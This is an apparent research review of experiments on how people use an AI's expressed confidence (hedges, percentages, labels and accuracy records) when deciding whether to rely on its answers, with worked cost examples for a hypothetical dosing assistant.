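The analysis included only judgements where the participant had happened to see the wording the rule would have chosen. For all three models, participants' estimates in this subset were better calibrated than with the default explanations, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. No participant used a system that followed the rule throughout, so the results only suggest how such a system might perform.

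Although the rule improved participants' estimates, it did not make their own final answers to the exam questions more accurate. Across all the exam-question experiments, participants kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's original answers to those questions were right 39%. Participants could recognise a doubtful answer, but most lacked the knowledge to replace it with a better one.

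An AI's hedges can improve people's answers when people are able to check. In September 2023, 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions in an online experiment, using any sources they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the questions. For one of these groups, half the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The hedges were placed at random, so they were unrelated to whether an answer was right.

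| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Got the question right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% |
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy, compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results do not establish that first-person hedges work better. The groups did differ in willingness to use the system, which averaged 2.9 out of 5 with first-person hedges and 3.4 with impersonal ones.

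An exploratory breakdown suggests that the two kinds of hedge may work differently. The next table covers only the questions the AI got wrong.

| Group | Accuracy when the AI's answer had no hedge | Accuracy when it had a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 33% | – |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 33% | 48% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 44% | 52% |

Impersonal hedges seem to have made people doubt only the hedged answers, while first-person hedges seem to have made them warier of the whole system, including answers that sounded confident. If hedged answers are more likely to be wrong, impersonal hedges are more useful to someone deciding which answers to check, because they focus doubt on those answers. However, the differences were small and came from an unplanned analysis, so a developer would need to test them again.

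When the AI was right, an impersonal hedge also cut people's accuracy from 95% to 83%, compared with a gain of about 15 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, hedges placed at random improve users' answers only if the AI is wrong more than about 43% of the time. Few deployed systems are wrong that often, so an uninformative hedge on every other answer would usually make users less accurate. Hedges that appeared mostly on wrong answers would work much better.

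When the AI was wrong, people got about half of the questions right even if it hedged, compared with 65% for people who had no AI. People without the AI searched the internet on 93% of questions, while those who saw unhedged answers searched on only 19%.

### Labels that point the wrong way

Hedges in real systems track their accuracy, but imperfectly. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond when an AI's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it is right, and when it is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants chose an answer, saw advice from a simulated AI with high, medium or low stated confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone were right about 26% of the time.

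On eight puzzles, the confidence label was appropriate, meaning high for right advice or low for wrong advice. It was misleading on seven and medium on five. After the advice, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label was appropriate and by 2 points when it was misleading.

The conditions that the researchers call "calibrated" and "miscalibrated" differ more in discrimination than in calibration. In the calibrated condition, the labels perfectly separate right advice from wrong, and in the miscalibrated condition they are reversed. A real system falls somewhere in between. The experiment doesn't show how people would respond to confidence that is well calibrated but discriminates poorly.

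Wrong labels did two kinds of harm, and Fregosi and colleagues measured each with an odds ratio. The first compares the odds that people dropped a right answer for wrong advice with the odds that they kept it. The second compares the odds that people kept a wrong answer after right advice with the odds that they corrected it. For both, a value above 1 means the harmful response was more common.

| Confidence label | Dropping a right answer for wrong advice | Staying wrong despite right advice |
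|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

High confidence made people more likely to drop a right answer for wrong advice, though most still kept it. Low confidence had a stronger effect, and people mostly failed to take right advice when the AI expressed it. If a system is usually right, expressing needless doubt could therefore lead users to miss many right answers. Neither ratio counts it as harm from the advice when someone switches from a wrong answer to the AI's different wrong answer, though this is a common form of overreliance.

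Participants also rated how useful the advice was on a four-point scale. Advice given with high confidence averaged 2.48, and advice given with low confidence averaged 1.87. Whether the confidence label was accurate made less difference: advice with accurate labels averaged 2.21, only slightly above the 2.09 for advice with misleading ones. A developer who relied on user ratings would therefore have a much stronger reason to make the AI sound confident than to make its confidence accurate.

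Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. The experiment also had no group that saw advice without labels, so it shows that informative labels are better than misleading ones, but not how often labels must be right to be better than none.

### How people read words and percentages

People have to infer from a phrase such as "most likely" how far to rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people in a simulated trivia task relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

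| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

These shares show that a phrase's literal meaning is a poor guide to whether people will rely on it, though they are not the probabilities people had in mind. "Most likely" can describe an answer with a 60% chance of being right, yet people relied on it almost as often as on "I'm sure". "Pretty sure" and "quite sure" look like near-synonyms, but the share of people who relied on the answer was about 40 percentage points higher for "quite sure". About half of the participants relied on an answer introduced by "pretty sure", so the same phrase would lead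 some users to accept an answer and others to check it.

The smaller differences may be noise. Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. If so, the 95% interval is 34–70% for "pretty sure" and 48–83% for "fairly sure", so those two could be equally convincing. The interval for "quite sure" is 75–98%, which doesn't overlap with the interval for "pretty sure".

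Terranova and colleagues found that speakers of different languages also read different degrees of confidence into phrases like "likely". A developer who wants "likely" to mean 80% therefore can't assume that readers will take it that way, in English or in translation.

Percentages make an AI's stated confidence unambiguous, but people still have to interpret them. Fregosi and colleagues note that some studies have treated 75% as high confidence and others as medium. They used labels instead, reasoning that lay people often struggle with probabilities. But a user can't tell from a label whether an answer clears a threshold of 90% or 99%.

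*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people act differently when the percentages they see are accurate. The percentages came from small neural networks that predicted rain or loan repayment, rather than from a chatbot. In the rain task, 150 people saw the chance of rain for each of 20 days and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan task, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could revise their rating. They gained or lost up to 10 cents per loan. In both tasks, participants learned the actual outcome after each case.

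Each participant saw one of five versions of the percentages. Recalibration cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. But it hardly changed the correlation between the displayed percentages and participants' ratings, and participants did not report more trust in the recalibrated model.

This is weaker evidence against calibration than it sounds. The correlation measures how closely people's ratings rise and fall with the percentages, and recalibration leaves the order of the cases almost unchanged. If a forecast says 90% on days when it rains 70% of the time, correcting the figure may help someone decide whether to cancel an outdoor event, yet the correlation may stay about the same. The result shows that accurate percentages did not make people follow the model more closely, but not whether their decisions got better. With only 30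 or 35 people per version and fairly small errors to correct, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

People did follow the model more closely when the researchers distorted the percentages. They drew on *prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. The weight of a probability p is

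w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Nizri and colleagues took γ = 0.71 from a survey of Americans. At this value, people weigh a stated 90% as if it were 79%, and a stated 10% as if it were 17%. The researchers therefore adjusted each calibrated percentage so that people would weigh it as the true probability. For people to give 90% its full weight, the display has to show about 97%. (The approximate formula they used shows 99.8%.) In both tasks, the adjusted percentages correlated significantly more strongly with people's ratings than the unadjusted calibrated ones did. They also did better than a control version that paired similar percentages with random outcomes, which suggests that people noticed whether the percentages predicted the outcomes.

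Some researchers defend exaggerating an AI's confidence, and Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found that doing so could improve people's accuracy. Fregosi and colleagues reply that in demanding or high-stakes work, exaggerated confidence makes people more likely to accept bad advice. It can also lead people to skip checks they need. If an AI displays 99.8% confidence in answers that are right only 90% of the time, someone who takes the display literally and needs 99% confidence before skipping a check would accept those answers unchecked. Displaying the measured probability at least lets a careful user decide correctly whether to check.

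### When people have other evidence

In some settings, people hardly use confidence at all. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI systems. In one phase, each team agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers, each with a confidence percentage and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The tournaments produced 1,440 such decisions. One researcher watched the recordings and noted what each team seemed to rely on when it revised an answer.

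Agreement between the two AI systems guided 55% of these revisions and the players' own knowledge 35%. Explanations guided 4% and confidence about 2%. (This is agreement between different systems, not between one model's repeated answers.)

The players were probably right to ignore the percentages. When the AI systems and the humans disagreed, picking the answer with the highest confidence did little better than chance. Different people built the 16 systems, so 93% from one did not mean the same as 93% from another. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine. One system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. The team kept its own answer, nitrogen.

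Teams that relied on confidence were right only about half the time, but the researchers' detailed breakdown implies there were just 11 such decisions. The researchers also report that teams were always right when they followed an answer the AI systems agreed on. This is partly because the researchers excluded cases in which nobody had the right answer.

The teams' final answers were right 82% of the time, compared with 43% for their first answers and 59% for an AI teammate picked at random. But an AI's agreement could also mislead a team. In 31 cases, the team started with a wrong answer, one AI repeated it and the other gave the right answer. The team failed to switch in 20 of them. Whether an explanation contained quotations was a good predictor of whether players would choose it, but the coherence of its reasoning was a better guide to whether it was right. Like the length effect, this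 suggests that people use features of the text that are easy to see.

The study is observational, so it cannot show what players would have done with better confidence scores, but it helps explain why confidence matters much more in some experiments than in others. The puzzle solvers had a single adviser, a weak answer of their own and no way to look anything up, so the confidence label was their main new evidence about the advice. The quiz players could compare two AI systems and draw on years of experience. Professionals may resemble the quiz players when they know a subject well, but they may be more like the puzzle solvers when a case falls outside their expertise, which is when they are most likely to ask an AI.

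The effect of a hedge also depends on whether people can act on their doubts. The readers in the exam-question experiments had no better source of answers, so a well-placed hedge changed their estimates but not their answers. The people with medical questions could search the internet, and even randomly placed hedges led them to better answers. Where the interface marks uncertainty may matter less. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found no significant difference in people's confidence in an AI's answers whether the display marked uncertainty on single words or on the whole answer.

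Most of these experiments also used an AI that was wrong about half the time or more. Participants could therefore gain a lot from being suspicious, and they saw errors often enough to learn that suspicion helped. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, a user may go through dozens of cases without seeing a hedged answer turn out to be wrong. None of these experiments tested whether people would still check hedged answers after that.

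## How people respond to accuracy they are told about or see

Someone who has never seen an AI's results can judge it only by how it presents its answers. Experiments suggest that once people are told an AI's accuracy or see it for themselves, they decide whether to follow it mostly by that record, even if the record is very short.

### Confident human advisers

People treat human advisers in a similar way. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 377 people, mostly students, to guess the weights of five people from photographs. A fictional adviser then suggested a weight, with high or low confidence, and was either right all five times or wrong all five times. Some participants learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, some never did, and others could buy this feedback with tickets for a prize draw. The table shows how far people moved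 from their first guess towards the adviser's, where 1 means all the way.

| Feedback on the adviser | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance. When feedback was free, people judged advisers by their accuracy, moving 0.82 of the way towards the advice of accurate advisers and 0.53 of the way towards that of inaccurate ones.

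Confidence also discouraged people from checking. Given five chances to buy feedback on an adviser, participants did so 0.63 times on average when the adviser was confident and 1.58 times when the adviser was unconfident. An overconfident adviser can therefore stay influential partly because people don't look for evidence that the adviser is wrong.

People don't always penalise overconfidence, even after learning that the confident person performed poorly. In experiments reported in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), participants compared a confident person with a cautious one, then learned that the confident person had done badly. They now preferred the cautious person if the other had expressed confidence in words, but still preferred the confident person if the confidence had shown only in posture or tone of voice. Tenney and colleagues attribute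 this difference to *plausible deniability*. A poor result clearly contradicts "I'm certain I did well", but speaking loudly doesn't commit a person to any definite claim. When the researchers tied the nonverbal confidence to a specific claim, participants did hold it against the person.

Users might likewise punish an AI more for a wrong answer marked "95% sure" than for one that merely sounds certain. This is a guess, because these experiments involved only people.

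### Confidence and a record side by side

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found that reported and observed accuracy both affect how much people trust a model. High reported accuracy made people follow the model more often only if its observed accuracy was also high. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) tested what happens when people also see the model's confidence.

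They recruited 1,224 American crowd workers to make 40 predictions about whether a person at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. For each one, participants read a profile and made their own prediction. They then saw the model's prediction with a confidence score, gave a final answer, and rated how likely the model was to be right. The researchers varied three things between groups:

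- Confidence was either 50–80% or 80–100% on every prediction.
- Reported accuracy, which participants learned at the start, was 60% or 90%.
- Observed accuracy on the first 20 predictions was 55% or 95%, which means 11 or 19 right.

Participants got no feedback on individual predictions. After the first 20, the researchers told them the model's score and their own. Every group then saw the same 20 yes-or-no predictions, of which 16 were right.

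The next table shows the effect of each factor on those last 20 predictions, measured in *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Higher confidence | Higher reported accuracy | Higher observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the model's predictions were right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
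| Share of final answers that matched the model's | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switching to the model's answer after disagreeing | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

Higher confidence made people think the predictions were more likely to be right, but it didn't make people more inclined to follow them. The 95% interval for its effect on switching to the AI's prediction runs from −0.08 to 0.15, which rules out more than a small effect. Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on switching and trust.

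Before people had seen a record, the differences were smaller. Confidence again clearly affected belief but had little or no effect on how often people switched. Raising the reported accuracy from 60% to 90% made people switch more often, but by only 5.5 percentage points in the groups with the less accurate models.

Rechkemmer and Yin suggest several reasons why people would believe a model more when it is confident but not follow it more often. People may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. They may also switch to the model's answer only when their belief in it passes some threshold, so a modest rise in belief often wouldn't change their decision. The effect on belief may also come partly from how belief was measured. Participants rated the model's chance of being right on the same scale as the confidence score they had just seen, so they may have used that score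 as a starting point.

The comparison is also between groups. People whose model always gave confidence above 80% followed its predictions about as often as people whose model's confidence was always below 80%. This doesn't show whether the same person would follow a prediction marked 98% more readily than one marked 81%, which is what matters for choosing answers to check. The confidence label had a clear effect in the logic-puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, where it changed from puzzle to puzzle.

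Rechkemmer and Yin warn that people may rely too much on a record as short as 20 cases. So few cases leave the true accuracy very uncertain, as the earlier intervals showed. But it made sense to take the record seriously when it contradicted the reported figure. If the reported 90% had applied to these cases, the chance of 11 or fewer right answers would have been about 6 in 100,000. If the reported 60% had applied, the chance of 19 or more would have been about 1 in 2,000.

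The researchers had chosen the cases so that the model would get 80% of the last 20 right, whichever record participants had seen. Participants who had seen the poor record were still less willing to accept the same advice. On their own, participants got about 63% of these cases right, so they would have done better on average by accepting every prediction.

Participants also had little at stake, receiving $1.50 plus $1 if one randomly chosen answer was right. The models were small classifiers rather than chatbots, and the researchers tested only extreme levels of observed accuracy. It is unknown whether professionals with much more to lose would also ignore confidence, or whether people would do so after seeing a middling accuracy of 80%.

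### Learning whether a single answer was right

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American users of generative AI one screenshot each of a chatbot's answer. The question was about caring for a house plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Half of the versions of the answers were wrong, and the wrong starting dose of labetalol was five times the right one.

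Some screenshots had no indicator of how reliable the answer was. Others showed high or low confidence as a label, a percentage or a speech bubble. The rest showed icons for sources, with or without wording that conveyed confidence. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

At first, participants gave answers marked with high confidence an average accuracy rating of 3.77, and those marked with low confidence 3.62. They rated right answers 3.78 and wrong answers 3.63, so they could barely tell them apart, like the readers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Ratings also differed little between types of indicator, and often did not differ from ratings given without an indicator.

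Once participants knew whether the answer was right, correctness had a very large effect on trust (*d* = 1.94), and the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect.

The effect of confidence was bound to shrink once people knew whether an answer was right, because confidence helps them guess that and they have little use for it afterwards. The drop therefore doesn't show that confidence is unimportant, since people making real high-stakes decisions have to act before they find out. The small effects in the first ratings are better evidence that these indicators do little.

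Participants also treated one answer as a substantial record. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, trust in the chatbot rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. Suppose a user thinks that a system's accuracy is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%, and so expects 75%. A right answer should raise that estimate to 78% and a wrong one should lower it to 67%. The drop is about three times the rise, as it was in the experiment, because an error is more surprising. (Ratings of trust don't translate into probabilities, so this doesn't show that participants reacted by the right amount.)

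Warren and colleagues also found that confident errors reduced trust slightly more than errors marked with low confidence. They therefore suggest that developers err on the side of low confidence. But the puzzle experiment showed that needless doubt has drawbacks too.

Part of the difficulty is that people don't agree on what "confidence" means. In interviews with eight AI users aged 16 to 29, Warren and colleagues heard at least four interpretations of a percentage:

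- the chance that the answer is right
- the share of the answer that is accurate
- how much of the answer comes from the source it cites
- a sign that the AI has already checked its answer

Several people changed how they interpreted a figure such as "85%" within the same interview. This matters because a user who reads it as the chance that the answer is right will check the answer when an error would be serious, while one who thinks the AI has already verified the answer may not.

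In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health or medical advice. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked its answers. They were more likely to search online or look at the sources it gave.

The experiment has two large limitations. Each participant saw only one answer, so it couldn't show how people learn whether a system's confidence is reliable. Participants also rated the answer without having to act on it, which gave them little reason to pay attention to the indicators.

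### The lasting effect of confident errors

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to study how people's use of an AI's confidence changes over many answers. Each participant saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence in that answer. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they had judged correctly.

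The AI was normally right 70% of the time, with confidence between 45% and 85% for right answers and between 20% and 55% for wrong ones. For one group, it got questions 11 to 15 all wrong, with confidence between 70% and 100%. It then returned to normal for the last 45 questions.

The group that saw five confident errors bet about 5 cents per question and judged 78% of answers correctly. The control group, which saw no such errors, bet about 7 cents and judged 89% correctly. After question 15, the control group earned 5.2 cents per question and the other group earned 4.0.

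A third group instead saw five correct answers given with very low confidence. These answers reduced people's bets less than the confident errors did, but earnings still fell to 4.2 cents per question. A developer who measured only trust could therefore miss much of the harm from underconfidence.

Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Earned per question afterwards | Average bet after question 40 | Judged correctly up to question 40 | Judged correctly after question 40 |
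|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 4.8¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.0¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 4.0¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 3.7¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 2.9¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

The effect of a single error on bets could be due to chance. After five or more, people's judgement partly recovered, but their bets stayed about a cent or more below those of the control group. People can apparently regain much of their ability to use a confidence signal and remain reluctant to bet much on it.

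It wasn't unreasonable for users to stay cautious. They had no sign that the run of errors was over, and a system that had made five confident errors in a row might make another.

People can use an AI's confidence well under good conditions. The control group was right 89% of the time, and even a perfect judge would have reached only about 91%, given how the simulation worked. People got immediate feedback on every answer, and their only evidence was the AI's confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.96. Real confidence signals are much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so people would gain less from learning to use them.

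The game is also relevant to the case for exaggerating an AI's confidence. Results from Vodrahalli and colleagues support exaggeration, but Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that the study did not examine effects over time. Exaggerated confidence that helps with a single decision could do harm once users have seen several confident errors.

Later work has found similar results. In *Are you sure about that?*, Capiola, Harris and colleagues (2025) had each participant do an online image-classification task with models that differed in confidence and accuracy. In most cases, people trusted the confident but inaccurate models less, and they made slower and worse decisions with them.

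People who know that an AI's confidence is wrong may still correct for it in the wrong direction. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compared people with and without help in judging an AI's calibration. Those with help trusted an overconfident AI less, as they should. But they also trusted an underconfident AI's predictions less, with an average rating of 4.4 instead of 5.0, even though such an AI is right more often than its confidence suggests.

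### A reported record and experience without feedback

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) told 27 students that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, then had them solve visual puzzles with its help. Participants got 37.0% right on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. Everyone saw the 76% figure, so the experiment can't show what difference the figure made.

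The reported accuracy of 76% was misleading because it roughly averaged two systems, one with 87.9% accuracy on its test data and another that had solved 10 of 16 puzzles (62.5%). Participants used a different system in each half of the experiment, so the figure was too low for one and too high for the other. The gap between 49.8% and 76% is therefore not clear evidence of underreliance.

The AI was even less accurate for the decisions that mattered most, those in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The researchers analysed 206 of these, and their percentages imply that the AI was right in only about 52%. People adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 36% when they were most confident.

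Working with a system for longer doesn't necessarily correct a poor estimate of its accuracy. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to assess an AI's output on 15 images of skin lesions. Each case came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that influenced the AI. Participants rated their trust and estimated the AI's accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimates. The researchers found no evidence that trust came closer to the AI's actual performance with experience.

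The obvious explanation is that participants never learned the correct diagnoses, so seeing more cases gave them little to learn from. The evidence is also weak, because Ventura and colleagues could not get reliable estimates when they tried to model how calibration changed from case to case.

The study also compared the effects of the cases people saw and what they read beforehand. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases and read one of five introductions, some with examples or a warning about the AI's limitations. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between participants' trust during the task and the AI's performance, and the introductions explained about another 3%.

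This comparison overstates how much people noticed. If everyone had rated their trust at 70% regardless of what they saw, the gap between their trust and the AI's performance would still have varied between sets, because the AI did better on some than on others. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introductions added 5.4%, so the two seem to have had similar effects on people's trust.

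### What people follow and what they should follow

People follow observed accuracy more than stated confidence, but that doesn't mean they should. Which is the better guide depends on how well each predicts whether the AI's next answer is correct, and on what the user already knows.

One common mistake is to apply an AI's overall accuracy to the cases where the user disagrees with it. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the AI is right with probability *a*, the user is right with probability *h*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

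a(1 − h) / (a(1 − h) + h(1 − a))

For the last 20 speed-dating predictions, *a* was 0.80 and *h* was about 0.63, so the chance that the AI is right when it and the user disagree would be about 70%. A user with no other evidence should still switch to the AI's answer, but less confidently than the 80% suggests. If both were right 80% of the time, the chance would be 50%, and the AI's record would give the user no reason to switch. A user who is much more accurate on some kinds of case than on others should calculate the chance separately for each kind.

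Whether users lose much by ignoring confidence depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. The dosing assistant from the first section was right 90% of the time. Suppose an error is as bad as having to make five checks, so an answer should be accepted unchecked only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. A user who goes by the record alone will accept all 1,000 answers, and the 100 errors will be as bad as 500 checks. A user who checks the 100 answers labelled "80% sure" will miss 72 errors, and the checks and missed errors together will be as bad as 460 checks. The first user loses little by ignoring the labels, because the labels' AUROC is only 0.60.

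People who stop paying attention to confidence once they have seen a record, as the speed-dating participants may have done, would miss a large saving if the confidence labels were better at picking out errors. If 72 of the 100 errors were among the "80% sure" answers instead of 28, the AUROC would be 0.84, and checking those answers would bring the total cost down to 240, less than half the cost of relying on the record alone.

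Users also can't rely on their own impression of a system's accuracy, because they see only some of its errors. Suppose a prescriber accepts all 900 of the assistant's "95% sure" answers and later notices a quarter of the 72 errors among them. The assistant will appear to have been right on 98% of these answers, when it was right on 92%. If the prescriber requires 95% accuracy, they would keep accepting answers that should be checked.

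## Choosing what the interface shows

Users see only some of a system's errors, so the interface has to show them what they need to decide which answers to check. A display is useful only if it improves those decisions, and we can use the dosing assistant to estimate how much each display could save.

### What better information can save

Suppose the assistant's 1,000 answers contain 100 errors. Each check costs $1 and always finds the right answer, while each error left uncorrected costs $10. Checking every answer costs $1,000, and so does accepting every answer. Checking only the 100 answers marked "80% sure" costs $100 and leaves 72 errors, which cost another $720, for a total of $820.

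If an error costs 15, the threshold for accepting an answer unchecked is 93.3%. A user who takes the "95% sure" label literally will accept those 900 answers, for a total cost of 1,180. Checking everything would cost 1,000, and a user who knows that such answers are right only 92% of the time will do so.

The table also gives accuracy by patient type from the earlier test: 96% for adults without kidney failure, 84% for children and 60% for adults with kidney failure. The table assumes that users apply the threshold exactly.

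| What the user sees | Total cost if an error costs 10 | Total cost if an error costs 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (90%) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Raw labels ("95% sure", "80% sure") | 820 | 1,180 |
| Measured accuracy for each label (92%, 72%) | 820 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy by type of patient | 580 | 720 |
| Measured accuracy for each label, with kidney failure shown separately | 520 | 680 |

In the last row, the user checks the 100 answers about kidney failure and the 100 marked "80% sure", and accepts the other 800, which contain 32 errors. The AI's accuracy varies a lot between types of patient in this example, and the saving would be smaller if it varied less. If an error is as bad as 100 checks, every row comes to 1,000, because no group reaches the 99% threshold and the user has to check every answer. The total would then fall only if each check took less effort.

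Real users don't apply thresholds exactly, so a display that looks good in this table may do little in practice.

### The AI's own hedges

Hedges such as "I think" or "it is likely" reach the user as part of the answer, so they need no special design. However, the same phrase can reflect different levels of confidence in different subjects. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They told the models to hedge when uncertain. For each sentence with a hedge, they sampled more replies to the same question and had another model judge which of them contradicted the sentence. They used the share that didn't contradict it as an estimate of the model's confidence, then averaged these estimates over all the sentences with the same hedge.

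These averages predicted the model's confidence fairly well on new questions from the same set, with a mean error between 0.08 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On other sets of questions, the error was between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. So a user who has learned how far to trust the AI's "likely" on one subject can't assume it means the same on another.

The models' hedges also reflected similar levels of confidence. Their order by confidence was fairly stable across subjects, but for most models this was partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as its own category. Without that category, the rank correlation between sets of questions fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether an answer has a hedge at all seems more informative than which hedge it has.

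Users can treat a hedge as a reason to check an answer, but they shouldn't skip checking just because an answer has no hedge. A model may make the same error repeatedly without hedging.

### A raw percentage

Users can easily compare a percentage with a threshold, which makes a wrong percentage more harmful. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) advises against presenting high verbal confidence as a calibrated probability unless someone has validated it for the specific task and deployment.

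Users are unlikely to notice when an AI's stated confidence is wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify cities from photographs with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. In the 80% group, only 26% of people recognised that the AI was overconfident, and most thought its confidence was appropriate.

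| AI's average confidence | Wrongly followed bad advice | Wrongly rejected good advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | – | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 41% | – | 7.2 points |

An average error of 10 points in either direction thus removed at least about 40% of the advice's benefit. This is better evidence for calibration than the rain and loan experiments by Nizri and colleagues, because it is based on whether people's answers were right rather than how closely they followed the AI.

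In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on its results. About three-quarters now recognised the problem. People with the overconfident AI followed less bad advice, but they also rejected more good advice, and their overall results were no better. A developer who knows a percentage is too high should correct it, since a warning leaves users to guess the right figure.

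### A high or low label

A label such as "high confidence" is easier to read than a percentage, but the developer has to decide where "high" begins. Suppose the dosing assistant's interface shows "high" when measured accuracy is at least 90%. That threshold suits a user for whom an error means a loss of 10. If an error means a loss of 15, a user who accepts every "high" answer has a total loss of 1,180, the same as with the misleading raw percentage. One label can serve only users with similar stakes, so an instruction such as "check this dose before use" is clearer, because it shows what the developer has assumed.

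The evidence on labels is mixed. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* cites a 2023 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which found that ordered categories can guide people's use of a model more effectively than other displays of uncertainty. Warren and colleagues, who used chatbot screenshots, found that labels and percentages led to similar ratings.

Categories can also make a confidence rating look better founded than it is. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked six models about their earlier answers on predicting risk in child welfare. In 331 cases, a model chose "N/A" when asked for its confidence as a percentage but gave a category when asked for one. The test didn't examine whether the categories were accurate, but an interface that asks only for "high" or "low" would hide that the model hadn't given a number.

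### Highlighted words, warnings and hidden answers

Highlighting uncertain words could in principle show users which part of an answer to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this with 192 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone saw the same AI answers, half of them wrong, and could open links or search the web. There were four versions of the interface:

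- no information about uncertainty
- a bar showing the AI's verbal uncertainty about the whole answer
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty
- words shaded in darker red the lower their token probability

Word-level shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose both when the AI was right (from 83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (from 52% to 57%), so the shading didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Agreement may have risen because a few red words make the rest of the answer look verified.

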